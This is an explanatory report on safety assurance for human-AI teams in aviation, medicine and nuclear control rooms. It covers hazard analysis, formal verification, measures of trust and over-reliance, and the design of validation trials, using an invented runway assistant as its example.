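| Dynamic connectivity | Links between them appear or disappear | How does the tower learn that approach is no longer receiving orders? |

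To show that designers use such arrangements, Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, from collision-avoidance systems to drone light shows. All nine dynamics appeared, and systems not yet in service tended to have more of them than those already flying. Kopeikin and colleagues caution that the sample does not represent all aerospace systems. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues add that the MIT team found most of the examples while reading about teaming, and that unusually complicated teams are likely to be common in that literature. The sample is therefore weak evidence of how common the dynamics are, though it is good evidence that all nine occur.

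Kopeikin then applied STPA-Teaming to crewed and uncrewed aircraft that fly a mission together, and found causal factors arising from collaboration that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Neogi and colleagues explain that working through the nine dynamics can expose unsafe combinations of commands that a more abstract analysis would miss. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and the method's inventor did the analysis. A second analysis by any method might also have found something new. A fairer test would give two teams the same system and the same number of days, with one team using ordinary STPA and the other using STPA-Teaming.

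The extension also depends on the analyst's judgement. According to Neogi and colleagues, analysts currently use rules of thumb to get from an unsafe combination to the scenario behind it, and a general template for the control structure would help. *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) uses another such extension.

### Proving that a pilot and a co-pilot are safe together

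Developers can check some requirements in a mathematical model before anyone builds the system. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) does this for short passenger flights over a city, with a human pilot and an autonomous co-pilot. The co-pilot helps with take-off and landing, and when a sensor is unreliable or a landing is aborted, but the pilot has the final say. The paper's requirements for good teamwork come from crew resource management, the practices by which airline crews divide tasks and check each other's work.

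They described the team in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), which records the parts of a system and the connections between them. With an addition called AGREE, they gave each part a contract: if its inputs satisfy certain assumptions, its outputs will satisfy certain guarantees. AGREE then checks whether the contracts together imply the safety requirement for the whole team. In outline, the researchers proved that

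*operator meets requirements* and *co-pilot meets requirements* ⇒ *team meets safety requirements*.

The researchers then had to show that the co-pilot meets its requirements. They had written it in Soar, a language for building software agents, so they developed a translator from Soar into the input language of nuXmv, a model checker. Unlike a simulation, which runs through a selection of cases, a model checker can establish whether any state that the model can reach breaks a requirement, and the co-pilot passed this check.

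No such proof exists for the pilot, whose half of the condition is still an assumption. In the runway example, suppose the assistant marks a doubtful order at least 30 seconds before the take-off run, and the controller withdraws every marked order within 15 seconds (illustrative figures). Then no aircraft starts its take-off on a marked order. The proof is valid, but it doesn't cover a controller who needs 40 seconds because six pilots are calling. A proof from a model with Boeing's three-second assumption could have been equally valid.

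*A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* describes how the researchers partly relaxed the assumption by using another tool to analyse faults, including a delayed response by the pilot. A designer can use this kind of analysis to find how much delay the team can tolerate. At the runway, the margin would be 15 seconds, and a trial could then measure how often controllers exceed it.

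They also gave the co-pilot a learning function, which adapts to how early a pilot wants to hear about a potentially unreliable sensor, and proved every requirement again for the new version. Neogi and colleagues report that, in the same project, an agent's preferences settled after about 35 of 50 training trials but were sensitive to the starting values. The agent gave fewer false alarms when it could learn separate preferences for different kinds of error and phases of flight. A script played the part of the pilot in this training. If real pilots dismissed real warnings along with false ones, the system could learn their under-reliance and warn too rarely. One defence is a fixed limit beyond which the system must warn, whatever it has learned.

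A model can also leave out a dangerous situation. Researchers at Iowa State University found that engineers can't rely on verification results if the design model omits a safety-critical scenario. With their method, STPA+, engineers look for omissions in the safety constraints, the process models and the design of the decision-makers before verification. In the runway model, for example, an engineer might have treated the aircraft type as a fixed, correct value. The model checker would then never check a case where the aircraft had been swapped, and every proof would succeed.

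*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) proposes combining model checking with simulation in an assurance case. The runway case could cite the proof to show what follows from the 15-second assumption, and state the assumption as a claim that needs evidence from controllers.

### Simulating who has to watch whom

Having the assistant calculate a gap while the controller answers for it also creates work. *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) defines authority as the requirement to carry out a task and responsibility as accountability for its outcome. When the two fall to different people or machines, the responsible one has to obtain information, monitor the other and perhaps intervene. A list of who does what will not show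 this extra work.

One study simulated three aircraft on their way to a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. It combined five ways of dividing authority between the pilots and the air traffic controller with five ways of dividing responsibility, which made 25 arrangements. In 20 of them, at least one party had authority for a task that another was responsible for. The simulation gave the responsible party an extra monitoring task for each such mismatch. Each party's total load depended more on its responsibilities than on its authority.

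Giving the runway assistant more to do may therefore do little to reduce the controller's workload, as long as the controller is still responsible for the result. The simulated pilots and controller were deliberately made to act at once and without mistakes. If the work piles up even for them, training or more careful staff can't solve the problem, and the designers have to divide the work differently.

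Neogi and colleagues describe a later simulation at Penn State that tested how well monitoring catches a fault. Five electric drones delivered cookies on 30 missions, or 60 flights, in one simulated day. One drone had a degraded battery and, unless somebody noticed, would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight. The researchers varied who had which information, when monitoring took place, and whether it was basic, full or extended.

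None of these was perfect when judged on both faults detected and false alarms. Accuracy varied widely with when the checks were made and who had the information. Monitoring also gave everyone more tasks and more information to exchange, so more monitoring was not always better. When the workload rose, the simulated team members postponed checks until the checks were too late to help. In real operations, nobody may notice a missed check while everything is going well, which is why airline crews have explicit rules about when to monitor.

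At the invented airport, a rule that the controller must check every aircraft's type would face the same difficulty. If crews report the type only when they ask to taxi, a controller who checks when accepting the order may be too early to find anything. A controller who checks just before take-off would have the information but little time to use it. The designers could have the assistant compare each crew's report with the flight plan as soon as the report arrives, and alert the controller only if the two differ.

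Researchers disagree about how far better design can help people to monitor. Pritchett, who led the Penn State work, said in a talk that "human operators are poor monitors" and cited a 1951 report (Aerospace America, *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, 2026). Neogi and colleagues interpret the same report more narrowly, to mean that people are poor *passive* monitors. They want designers to distinguish the limits of human attention from the effects of bad tools and badly designed tasks. The narrower reading fits the experiments that Lee and See reviewed, in which operators missed failures mainly when they also had other tasks.

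There is less disagreement about the remedy. Pritchett argues that a pilot can delegate authority to a machine but not responsibility, so the machine should recognise when it is near its limits and ask for help. A runway assistant does this when it reports that two sources give different types for an aircraft. It can't report a problem it has no way to detect, such as both sources giving the same wrong type.

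### How often, and what is missing

An STPA scenario shows how a controller could come to accept a bad order, but not how often that will happen. With the earlier illustrative figures, a bad order gets through once in 20,000 suggestions. If controllers missed 60% of bad orders instead of 5%, one would get through in about 1,670. The scenario and the design requirement are the same in both cases, but a regulator might keep a runway open at the first rate and close it at the second. A formal proof can't provide the rate either, because it starts from what the controller is supposed to do. The simulations could produce a rate, but only for simulated decision-makers.

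Leveson and Thomas would object to the question. They argue that failure probabilities make sense only for events that follow a statistical pattern, and that software and people do not follow one. They are right that a person's miss rate changes with the workload, the display and the reliability of the machine, so analysts can't copy it from one tower to another. But wrong flight plans arrive at some rate, and controllers in a specified setting catch some proportion of the resulting errors. Trials with operators can measure that proportion, and testers can use the scenarios to choose which conditions to recreate.

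Hazard analysis also concentrates on what people do wrong. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. Removing the controller from a decision prevents the controller's errors, but it also removes the person who looks out of the window and sees that the aircraft is too small. An analyst who counts only unsafe commands might miss this loss and conclude that the change makes the runway safer. For each change of role, the analysts should therefore list what the controller currently puts right as well as what the controller could get wrong.

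Analysts may also run out of information. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three systems-safety methods in turn to an AI coding agent that a leading AI company uses internally. A definitive assessment would need operational data that the company has not published, so the researchers take each method as far as public information allows, describe the hazardous scenarios found so far, and specify what the company would have to disclose for the analysis to continue. If the airport's supplier refused to explain how the assistant ranks aircraft, the airport's analysts could do the same, recording the missing information as a finding along with the scenarios that depend on it.

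No method can show that the list of scenarios is complete. Neogi and colleagues write that, for complex systems in an open environment, "no design assurance process will ever identify all the hazards". A team can still roughly estimate how many scenarios it has missed by having two groups analyse the system separately. Suppose one group finds 20 scenarios, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. Together they have found 23. The second group found 12 of the first group's 20, or 60%. If its 15 scenarios are also 60% of the total, there are 25 scenarios, and two are on neither list.

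The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the groups work independently and that all scenarios are equally easy to find, whereas both groups are likely to miss the same obscure ones. A small overlap therefore clearly shows that the analysis needs more work, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that few scenarios were missed. The assurance case can claim that the analysts examined every command in the control structure and resolved each scenario they found. It should record that they may have missed some as a residual doubt, which a named manager has to accept.

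## Measuring trust and reliance in trials with operators

The safety team at the invented airport knows from the hazard analysis how a controller could come to accept a dangerous order. A trial with controllers can show how often that happens, but only if the team records more than clicks. The log entry for an accepted order is the same whether the controller checked the aircraft type, forgot to check it or had no means of checking.

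### Linking behaviour, ratings and interviews

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adopts a framework from CDAO, the department's AI office, that covers 13 topics in the use of an AI system. These include trust and reliance, workload, situation awareness and how well operators know the system's limits. Testers should measure trust under different operating conditions and compare it with how well the system performs in each. CDAO lists three kinds of measurement for this work: behavioural tests, surveys and interviews.

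The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets requirements for operational tests, which take place under realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it operates outside the range its developers expected, and whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI, so it wouldn't cover a runway assistant built on a language model. The department also concedes in its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) that its measures of human-autonomy teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

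To compare trust with performance, testers have to link the three kinds of measurement for each person and event. Suppose that after a change of runway direction, the controllers' average trust falls and they reject more orders. These results could be the same whether all the controllers had become sensibly cautious or some were rejecting good orders while others still accepted bad ones. The table shows illustrative linked records for four simulator events.

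| Event | What the controller did | Trust rating, 1 to 7 | Explanation in the interview | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested gap too short because of an old aircraft type | Accepted in 3 seconds | 6 | Assumed somebody had confirmed the type | The display hides where the type came from |
| The same | Accepted in 20 seconds | 3 | Had doubts, but six pilots were calling | Too little time to check |
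| Correct suggestion to hold a departure | Rejected in 2 seconds | 3 | Took it for another pointless reshuffle | Too many unimportant suggestions |
| Correct order | Rejected in 10 seconds | 6 | The crew had just asked for more time | None, because the controller knew something the assistant didn't |

The first two controllers made the same mistake, but a clearer display would help only the first. The fourth controller would count as under-reliant in a tally of clicks.

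The team can number every suggestion and put all recordings on one clock so that they can be linked. After the session, an interviewer replays a few moments and asks what the controller saw and expected. These moments should include good decisions, since a controller who is shown only mistakes will soon start to defend them. But people partly reconstruct their reasons afterwards. A controller who reports having looked at the aircraft type may only remember usually doing so. The team can use an eye tracker to check whether the controller looked at it this time.

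Workload and situation awareness help explain the mistakes. NASA's Task Load Index, a widely used questionnaire, asks people to rate six aspects of a task's workload, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends measuring workload in abnormal as well as normal conditions, as far as safety allows. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and about to happen. The guidebook recommends measuring it with more than self-report, which makes sense because people can't report what they failed to notice. One technique is to freeze the simulator, blank the screens and ask the controller, for example, which aircraft will reach the runway next. The interruption can make the controller more alert, so it should not come just before a planted error.

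### What a trust questionnaire can tell testers

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS), which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Testers reverse the scores for the negative statements and take the average.

Expert reviewers for George Mason University's online database of scales point out that Jian and colleagues tested words during development, but the finished scale consists of statements. The reviewers found no account of how the words became statements, and could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements as items. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the scale biases answers in a positive direction and that at least 100 reports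 had used it unaltered. A moderately high score could therefore be partly due to the questionnaire's bias.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) has since provided better evidence for the scale. It reports four online studies by researchers at Australia's national science agency and two universities. In each of the first two, 270 Americans read a short description of one AI system, such as a self-driving car or an app that diagnoses illness. Half read about a system that performed well or acted with integrity, and half about one that didn't. TIAS scores were about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better system in every comparison. The scores and background factors together accounted for more than 70% of the variation in how strongly people intended to use the system.

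The researchers then made a short form, the S-TIAS, from the three statements that performed best. People rate how confident they are in the assistant, how reliable it is and how far they can trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, the short form distinguished good systems from bad ones, as the full scale did, and predicted intentions about as well. It suits a simulator better than the full scale because a controller can answer three questions every 15 minutes without losing track of the traffic.

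However, participants in these four studies only read about an AI system and reported what they would do; none of them used one. The researchers call for studies of actual behaviour. The link between trust and intention may also be strong partly because people try to answer similar questions consistently.

A trust score has other weaknesses as evidence in an assurance case. It is not in the same units as the machine's performance, so nobody can say whether 5.6 out of 7 is too much trust in an assistant that is right 90% of the time. It also averages over conditions in which the assistant deserves different amounts of trust. Scores from different questionnaires may not be comparable. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compared the TIAS with a scale based on Lee and See's account of trust and found that they measure different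 things.

People may act against their own trust ratings. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study, participants, mostly nurses, reviewed short written cases with AI recommendations. On average they trusted the incorrect recommendations less than the correct ones, yet they accepted half of the incorrect ones. An evaluator who saw only the questionnaire might have concluded that their trust was well calibrated. A person with some doubts may still accept a recommendation because it looks plausible, saves effort or is hard to check.

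### Counting acceptances of right and wrong suggestions

Suppose that twenty controllers at the invented airport each judge 50 suggestions in a simulator. Of the 1,000 suggestions, 900 are right and 100 are wrong, with five wrong ones for each controller. The results are as follows (this trial and all calculations from it are illustrative):

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions | 810 | 90 | 900 |
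| Wrong suggestions | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The controllers accepted 85% of the suggestions from an assistant that was right 90% of the time, which looks slightly cautious. But the two rates that matter are

*over-reliance* = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions = 40 ÷ 100 = 40%

*under-reliance* = right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions = 90 ÷ 900 = 10%.

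According to the Department of Defense guidebook, trust is properly calibrated when people's reliance on the system matches its performance. An overall acceptance rate equal to the system's accuracy is not enough to show this. If an assistant is right on 900 of 1,000 suggestions, controllers who accept 90% of them at random match its accuracy exactly, but they also accept about 90 of the 100 wrong ones.

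Percentage correct is not much better as a summary. The controllers accepted 810 right suggestions and rejected 60 wrong ones, so they were correct on 87% of the total. If they had accepted everything, they would have scored 90%. By this measure the controllers made the results worse, even though they stopped 60 dangerous orders while needlessly rejecting 90 suggestions. Most of those rejections would only cause a delay, so the two kinds of error should not have equal weight.

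Testers often want a single number for how well people distinguish right from wrong suggestions. They can borrow one from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals:

*d′* = *z*(share of right suggestions accepted) − *z*(share of wrong suggestions accepted).

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Here *z*(0.90) is 1.28 and *z*(0.40) is −0.25, so *d′* is about 1.5. A controller who accepts right and wrong suggestions equally often has a *d′* of zero, however many they accept.

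*d′* measures how well controllers tell right suggestions from wrong ones, separately from how readily they accept suggestions in general. If a lecture on complacency made controllers warier of every suggestion, over-reliance would fall and under-reliance would rise, while *d′* might stay at 1.5. If the display showed the data source for each aircraft type, *d′* should go up. But *d′* can't replace the two rates, because it treats both kinds of error alike and becomes infinite when controllers reject every wrong suggestion, which is the result the airport hopes for.

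The trial also needs a control group that orders the same traffic without the assistant. Some of the controllers who accepted a bad order might have chosen the same order on their own, because the aircraft type was wrong in every source they had. Comparing the two groups would show how many of the 40 bad acceptances the assistant's suggestions caused.

### What twenty controllers can establish

The 100 wrong suggestions provide less information than 100 independent observations would. Over-reliance would be 40% at either of two extremes: every controller accepts two of the five, or eight controllers accept all five and twelve accept none. In the second case, the trial has effectively made only twenty observations, one per controller. The remedies differ too, since eight complacent controllers may need different training, while a mistake that everybody makes suggests a fault in the display.

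Statisticians describe this similarity within a person by a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 when one answer gives no hint of the same person's next answer and 1 when all of a person's answers agree. With *n* observations, *m* from each person, the effective sample size is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.2, which is an assumption here, the 100 wrong suggestions count as 100 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 56. The 95% interval for over-reliance is then roughly

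0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 56),

or 27% to 53%. With a correlation of 0.5, it would widen to 23% to 57%. The team should estimate the correlation from its own data, and collecting more controllers will usually narrow the interval faster than giving each controller more errors.

The interval is wide, but the trial still refutes the airport's claim that controllers accept at most 5% of bad orders, because even the bottom of the interval is five times that. Supporting such a claim is harder. Controllers who catch exactly 95% of bad orders have only a 5% chance of catching all 59 planted orders in the earlier plan, but that figure treats the orders as independent. If twenty controllers judge three orders each and the correlation is again 0.2, the 60 orders are equivalent to about 43 independent ones, and the chance of a perfect score rises to about 11%. To keep that chance at 5%, the airport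 needs either more planted orders or 59 controllers with one each.

A different calculation applies when testers only want to discover problems. If a problem affects a proportion *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* users runs into it is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a problem affects 10% of users, a trial with 15 users has a 79% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>15</sup>) of revealing it at least once. Testing 15 people is therefore a reasonable way to find common difficulties with a display. For a problem that affects 1% of users, the chance falls to 14%. These figures assume that somebody notices the problem when it occurs. When a user accepts a bad order without comment, the team can easily miss it unless they know which orders are bad.

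The formula also gives an upper limit on how common a problem could be when no participant shows it. If 15 users show no sign of a problem, the problem could still affect up to about 18% of users at the 95% confidence level. A report that "no participant had difficulty" would therefore be weak evidence in an assurance case.

### Experiments with clinicians

Recent experiments that count responses to right and wrong AI advice in dangerous work come mostly from medicine. One of the most realistic is reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In a simulated ward, 38 intensive care physicians treated a mannequin that represented six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, first alone and then after seeing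 a recommendation. The physicians believed the recommendation came from an AI, but the researchers had written it. Four recommendations were safe and two were extreme over- or underdoses. The researchers then asked whether the physician would stop the recommended treatment if it were about to start automatically.

The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives the first figure as 92% because it includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion. If the recommendations they didn't stop count as accepted, over-reliance was 17%, under-reliance was 29% and *d′* was about 1.5. The physicians could tell good advice from bad about as well as the invented controllers, but they were much more willing to refuse advice.

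Eye tracking worked for 19 of the physicians. They looked 37% more often at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look more at the AI's explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. They probably compared the recommendation with the dose they had already chosen. A runway controller who sees the assistant's order before forming a view has nothing to compare it with, and so might do worse than the physicians did.

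Festor and colleagues also measured how far the advice moved each dose, using

(final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose).

A physician who starts at a dose of 100, sees a recommendation of 200 and settles on 150 scores 0.5, having moved half of the way to the recommendation. This measure is useful when people can follow advice partly, as a controller does by widening a gap by less than the assistant suggests. The physicians' scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, even though the physicians stopped the unsafe ones far more often. Their ability to spot danger might have been missed if only the change in dose had been recorded.

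The 83% is probably higher than it would be in everyday practice. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge could inflate the figure, and the physicians were under no time pressure. A moderately wrong dose on a busy night would be harder to catch.

In a 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted examinations before and after seeing the AI's verdict and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). With changes of that size, average accuracy would improve unless the AI was wrong in nearly three-quarters of cases. An assurance case therefore needs the two figures separately, because the average can improve even as accuracy falls for patients whose images the AI misreads.

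### Do explanations and confidence displays reduce over-reliance?

Designers mostly try to reduce over-reliance in two ways, according to *Show me the evidence* (2026). They prompt people to weigh the evidence for themselves, or they help people understand the AI and its reliability by giving explanations or stating how certain its output is. Explanations are popular, but recent evidence on whether they help people catch errors is disappointing.

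*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on advice from AI that combines several kinds of data. When participants also saw explanations in ordinary language, they followed 74.6% of the correct advice, compared with 69.9% without explanations. They overrode 37.7% of the incorrect advice, down from 40.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The explanations raised a combined score for "appropriate reliance", but only because participants accepted more correct advice. The researchers warn against reading the higher score as evidence that people became better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

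Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, and then an explanation of it. Their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation, but their accuracy did not improve. In a control tower, higher confidence could be harmful if it led controllers to stop checking.

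*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews medical studies with similar results. In these studies, almost every type of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice, but did not necessarily help them tell correct from incorrect recommendations. The effect also depends on who sees the explanation. In one set of experiments on skin conditions, lay people who saw explanations deferred more to the AI, while experienced physicians resisted its incorrect advice better.

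In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had air traffic controllers watch two types of AI agent direct simulated traffic. The controllers found the techniques for showing the agents' reasoning helpful "to some extent", and Procter and colleagues conclude that such insight is an essential foundation for trust. These preliminary findings cover only what controllers think of the displays. Testing whether the displays help controllers catch more of an agent's mistakes would require a trial with planted errors.

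There is less evidence on confidence displays. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who answered questions together with an AI, a task with no risk to safety. The AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict when people switched to its answer, but explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The paper also cites a 2020 study in which confidence scores improved medical diagnosis, so the displays may help in some tasks. However, confidence is only useful if it is lower when the AI is wrong, and modern neural networks are often wrong with high confidence.

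At the runway, a confidence display would have failed on the morning of the aircraft swap, because the assistant had no sign that the aircraft type was out of date and would have shown high confidence in the 60-second gap. An explanation that the order "makes best use of the gap" would have been true but would not have helped the controller. A note that the type came from an unconfirmed flight plan would give the controller something to check. This fits earlier research, also cited in *AI, Take the Wheel*, in which explanations improved decisions when they showed where and why the AI might fail.

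Prompting people to think first has somewhat better support. The same paper cites a 2021 study in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to engage with an explanation before deciding. The airport could ask controllers to state their own order before seeing the assistant's, much as the intensive care physicians did. Controllers couldn't do that for every suggestion at 30 movements an hour (an illustrative figure), but they might manage it for the few that depend on unconfirmed data.

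Results from question answering or dermatology may not hold in the airport's tower, so the airport would have to test its own display. A convincing test takes more people than many projects expect. Suppose over-reliance is 40% with the old display and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 20% with the new one. If each controller sees five wrong suggestions and the correlation between a controller's responses is 0.2, the team would need about 30 controllers for each display at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a drop to 30% at the same threshold would take nearly 130 for each, more than a single airport employs. A small trial that finds "no significant difference" may therefore have had little chance of finding one. Having each controller use both displays reduces the number needed, as long as half of them start with the new one.

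### Rare errors, hand-picked crews and suspicious participants

In the illustrative trial, 1 suggestion in 10 was wrong, whereas the rate in the tower is supposed to be at most 1 in 1,000. Controllers who find errors as often as in the trial soon learn to look for more, so the trial probably understates over-reliance in service.

The team should analyse the first wrong suggestion each controller receives separately, because it is the part of the trial most like normal work. Suppose 12 of the 20 controllers accepted their first wrong suggestion, and together they accepted 28 of the 80 that followed. Over-reliance was then 60% at first and 35% afterwards. The first figure comes from only 20 observations, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 40% to 80%, but it is a better estimate of over-reliance in the tower than the overall 40%. If 1 in 1,000 suggestions is wrong, 60% over-reliance would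 let a bad order through about once in 1,700 suggestions. The figure is more realistic if the first error comes after a long run of good suggestions, perhaps on the controller's second or third day with the assistant.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that built up trust before introducing errors. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The review warns that an error rate of 12 in 40 makes it hard to apply these figures directly to practice. The comparison between groups is more robust,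 and it shows why the choice of participants matters.

If the airport had tested only its most experienced controllers, it might have missed most of the problem. The Department of Defense guidebook tells testers to assess training with representative users and to avoid engineers, contractors and hand-picked "golden" crews. The same rule makes sense for tests of reliance, so the twenty controllers should include trainees, people just back from leave and people who had no part in designing the assistant. Their experience should match that of an ordinary roster, including night shifts.

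In the intensive care experiment, senior physicians stopped slightly more of the unsafe recommendations than junior ones, but the difference was not significant. The juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and the seniors in 28%, so the two groups stopped or escalated almost the same share. Experienced controllers may likewise know more than trainees but ask for help less often, so a trial that gives participants no colleague to consult could make trainees look worse than they would be in the tower.

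Participants may also guess that the team has planted errors. Controllers have learned from training to expect problems in simulators, and signing a consent form for a study of AI will make them wonder about the AI. The team can reduce suspicion by describing the session as a test of the whole working position and including other ordinary disruptions, such as a missed radio call or an aborted landing. It should not tell controllers that the assistant is reliable, because that could create the over-reliance it wants to measure. Festor and colleagues told their physicians that the AI had performed well on past records but had not yet been tested on new patients, as is the case for many real products when they are introduced. They explained the deception to all the physicians afterwards.

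The wrong suggestions should come from the scenarios in the hazard analysis. An order that sends two aircraft onto the runway at once is easy to catch, so a trial full of such errors would make over-reliance look low. An order based on an outdated aircraft type is harder to catch because it looks normal. The team should therefore report over-reliance separately for each kind of error. The team's plan to have an outsider choose the errors resembles a safeguard for testing AI models in the Department of Defense manual, where testers keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see.

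An interviewer should ask each controller at the end of the session, before revealing anything, what they thought the trial was about and when they first suspected a planted error. If those who suspected nothing accepted many more bad orders than the rest, their acceptance rate is the better estimate of what would happen in the tower. If nearly everyone was suspicious from the start, the trial measured how well controllers catch errors when they are looking for them. That still gives an upper limit on how well they would do at work, since controllers who miss a bad order while looking for one are unlikely to catch it on a quiet afternoon after months of good suggestions.

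## Validating the complete interface: what regulators ask for

The trial with planted errors shows how controllers respond to the assistant's suggestions. In the tower they also talk to pilots, watch the radar, hand over to colleagues and keep working when a screen fails. Validation tests all of this together by having representative crews do realistic work with the finished interface, some of it during failures. The safety team then compares the crews' performance with limits it set beforehand.

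Checking the parts of an interface against guidelines is cheaper than validating the whole, but it can miss how the parts work together. *Integrated System Validation*, a 1997 report by O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses the accident at Three Mile Island as an example. A relief valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing water. The operators judged the amount of water in the system by the level in a connected tank. Steam forming in the reactor had pushed water into that tank, so the level was high, and the operators concluded that the system held too much water. A checklist for legibility and labelling would not have exposed the problem, because the gauge correctly showed the level in the tank.

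### The logic of a nuclear validation

In the abstract of a talk published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021), O'Hara defines integrated system validation as an evaluation that uses performance-based tests to determine whether the hardware, software and personnel together meet performance requirements and support safe operation of the plant. Boring and Lau (2015), in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms*, compare it to a factory acceptance test in which the operators' performance decides the result. Specialists first carry out design verification, checking the interface against an analysis of the operators' tasks. Validation with crews follows, to find deficiencies that the analysis missed.

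O'Hara and colleagues start from the principle that no set of tests can prove a design will always perform acceptably. A design can only survive serious attempts to show that it doesn't. Validation therefore starts from the assumption that performance is unacceptable until the data show otherwise. A test with few crews and noisy measurements may be unable to tell a good design from a bad one, and if the starting assumption were that the design is acceptable, such a test would favour approval.

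To predict performance in the plant from performance in a simulator, the team has to establish four kinds of validity:

- *System representation*: the simulator, crews and events are sufficiently like those in the plant.
- *Performance representation*: the measures and limits capture what matters for safety.
- *Test design*: nothing about the way the team ran the test offers another explanation for the results.
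- *Statistical conclusion*: the data support the prediction that performance will stay within the limits.

In an assurance case, these are the side claims for the step from a simulator result to a claim about the plant.

### Choosing the simulator, crews and scenarios

The simulator should reproduce the whole control room, including displays that no scenario requires. Operators may waste time searching the wrong display or confuse one control with another, and a partial interface would hide these problems. The simulator should also have the same delays, lighting and noise as the real room. For work elsewhere in the plant, a mock-up may be enough, but the test must allow for the time needed to put on protective clothing.

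As in the trial with planted errors, participants should be licensed operators of varied experience, and crews should not be hand-picked. O'Hara and colleagues would also run some sessions with the minimum number of staff and exclude anyone who took part in earlier evaluations. A small airport where most controllers have already helped with the design review or the trial with planted errors would have to borrow controllers from elsewhere and train them on the local runway.

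The team can't test every event, so it samples events that differ in ways likely to affect performance. The table adapts some of the nuclear categories to the invented runway, using illustrative airport scenarios.

| What to sample | Nuclear example | Scenario for the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | Starting up or shutting down the reactor | A busy hour with a change of runway direction |
| Failed instruments and displays | Loss of the computers that process alarms | The link to the assistant fails and the last order stays on the screen |
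| Accidents and disturbances | Loss of off-site power | An arriving aircraft declares an emergency |
| Human actions important to risk | Taking over a failed automatic system | Withdrawing an accepted order before take-off |
| Teamwork | A change of shift | A new controller takes over while the order is changing |
| Conditions that strain people | A sudden rise in workload after a quiet period | Six pilots call at once near the end of a night shift |

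O'Hara and colleagues also call for situations designed to provoke errors, to test whether crews can recover. They warn against choosing too many scenarios that are easy to run, follow a familiar textbook pattern or can only end in success.

The way the team assigns scenarios can also distort the result. If a weak crew gets the easy scenarios and a strong crew gets the hard ones, both may pass, and the team would not discover that the weak crew could not have handled the hard ones. Random assignment works only with many crews, so O'Hara and colleagues recommend giving each crew a similar mixture. The order should vary too. With three scenarios, one crew might take them in the order A, B, C, another B, C, A and another C, A, B.

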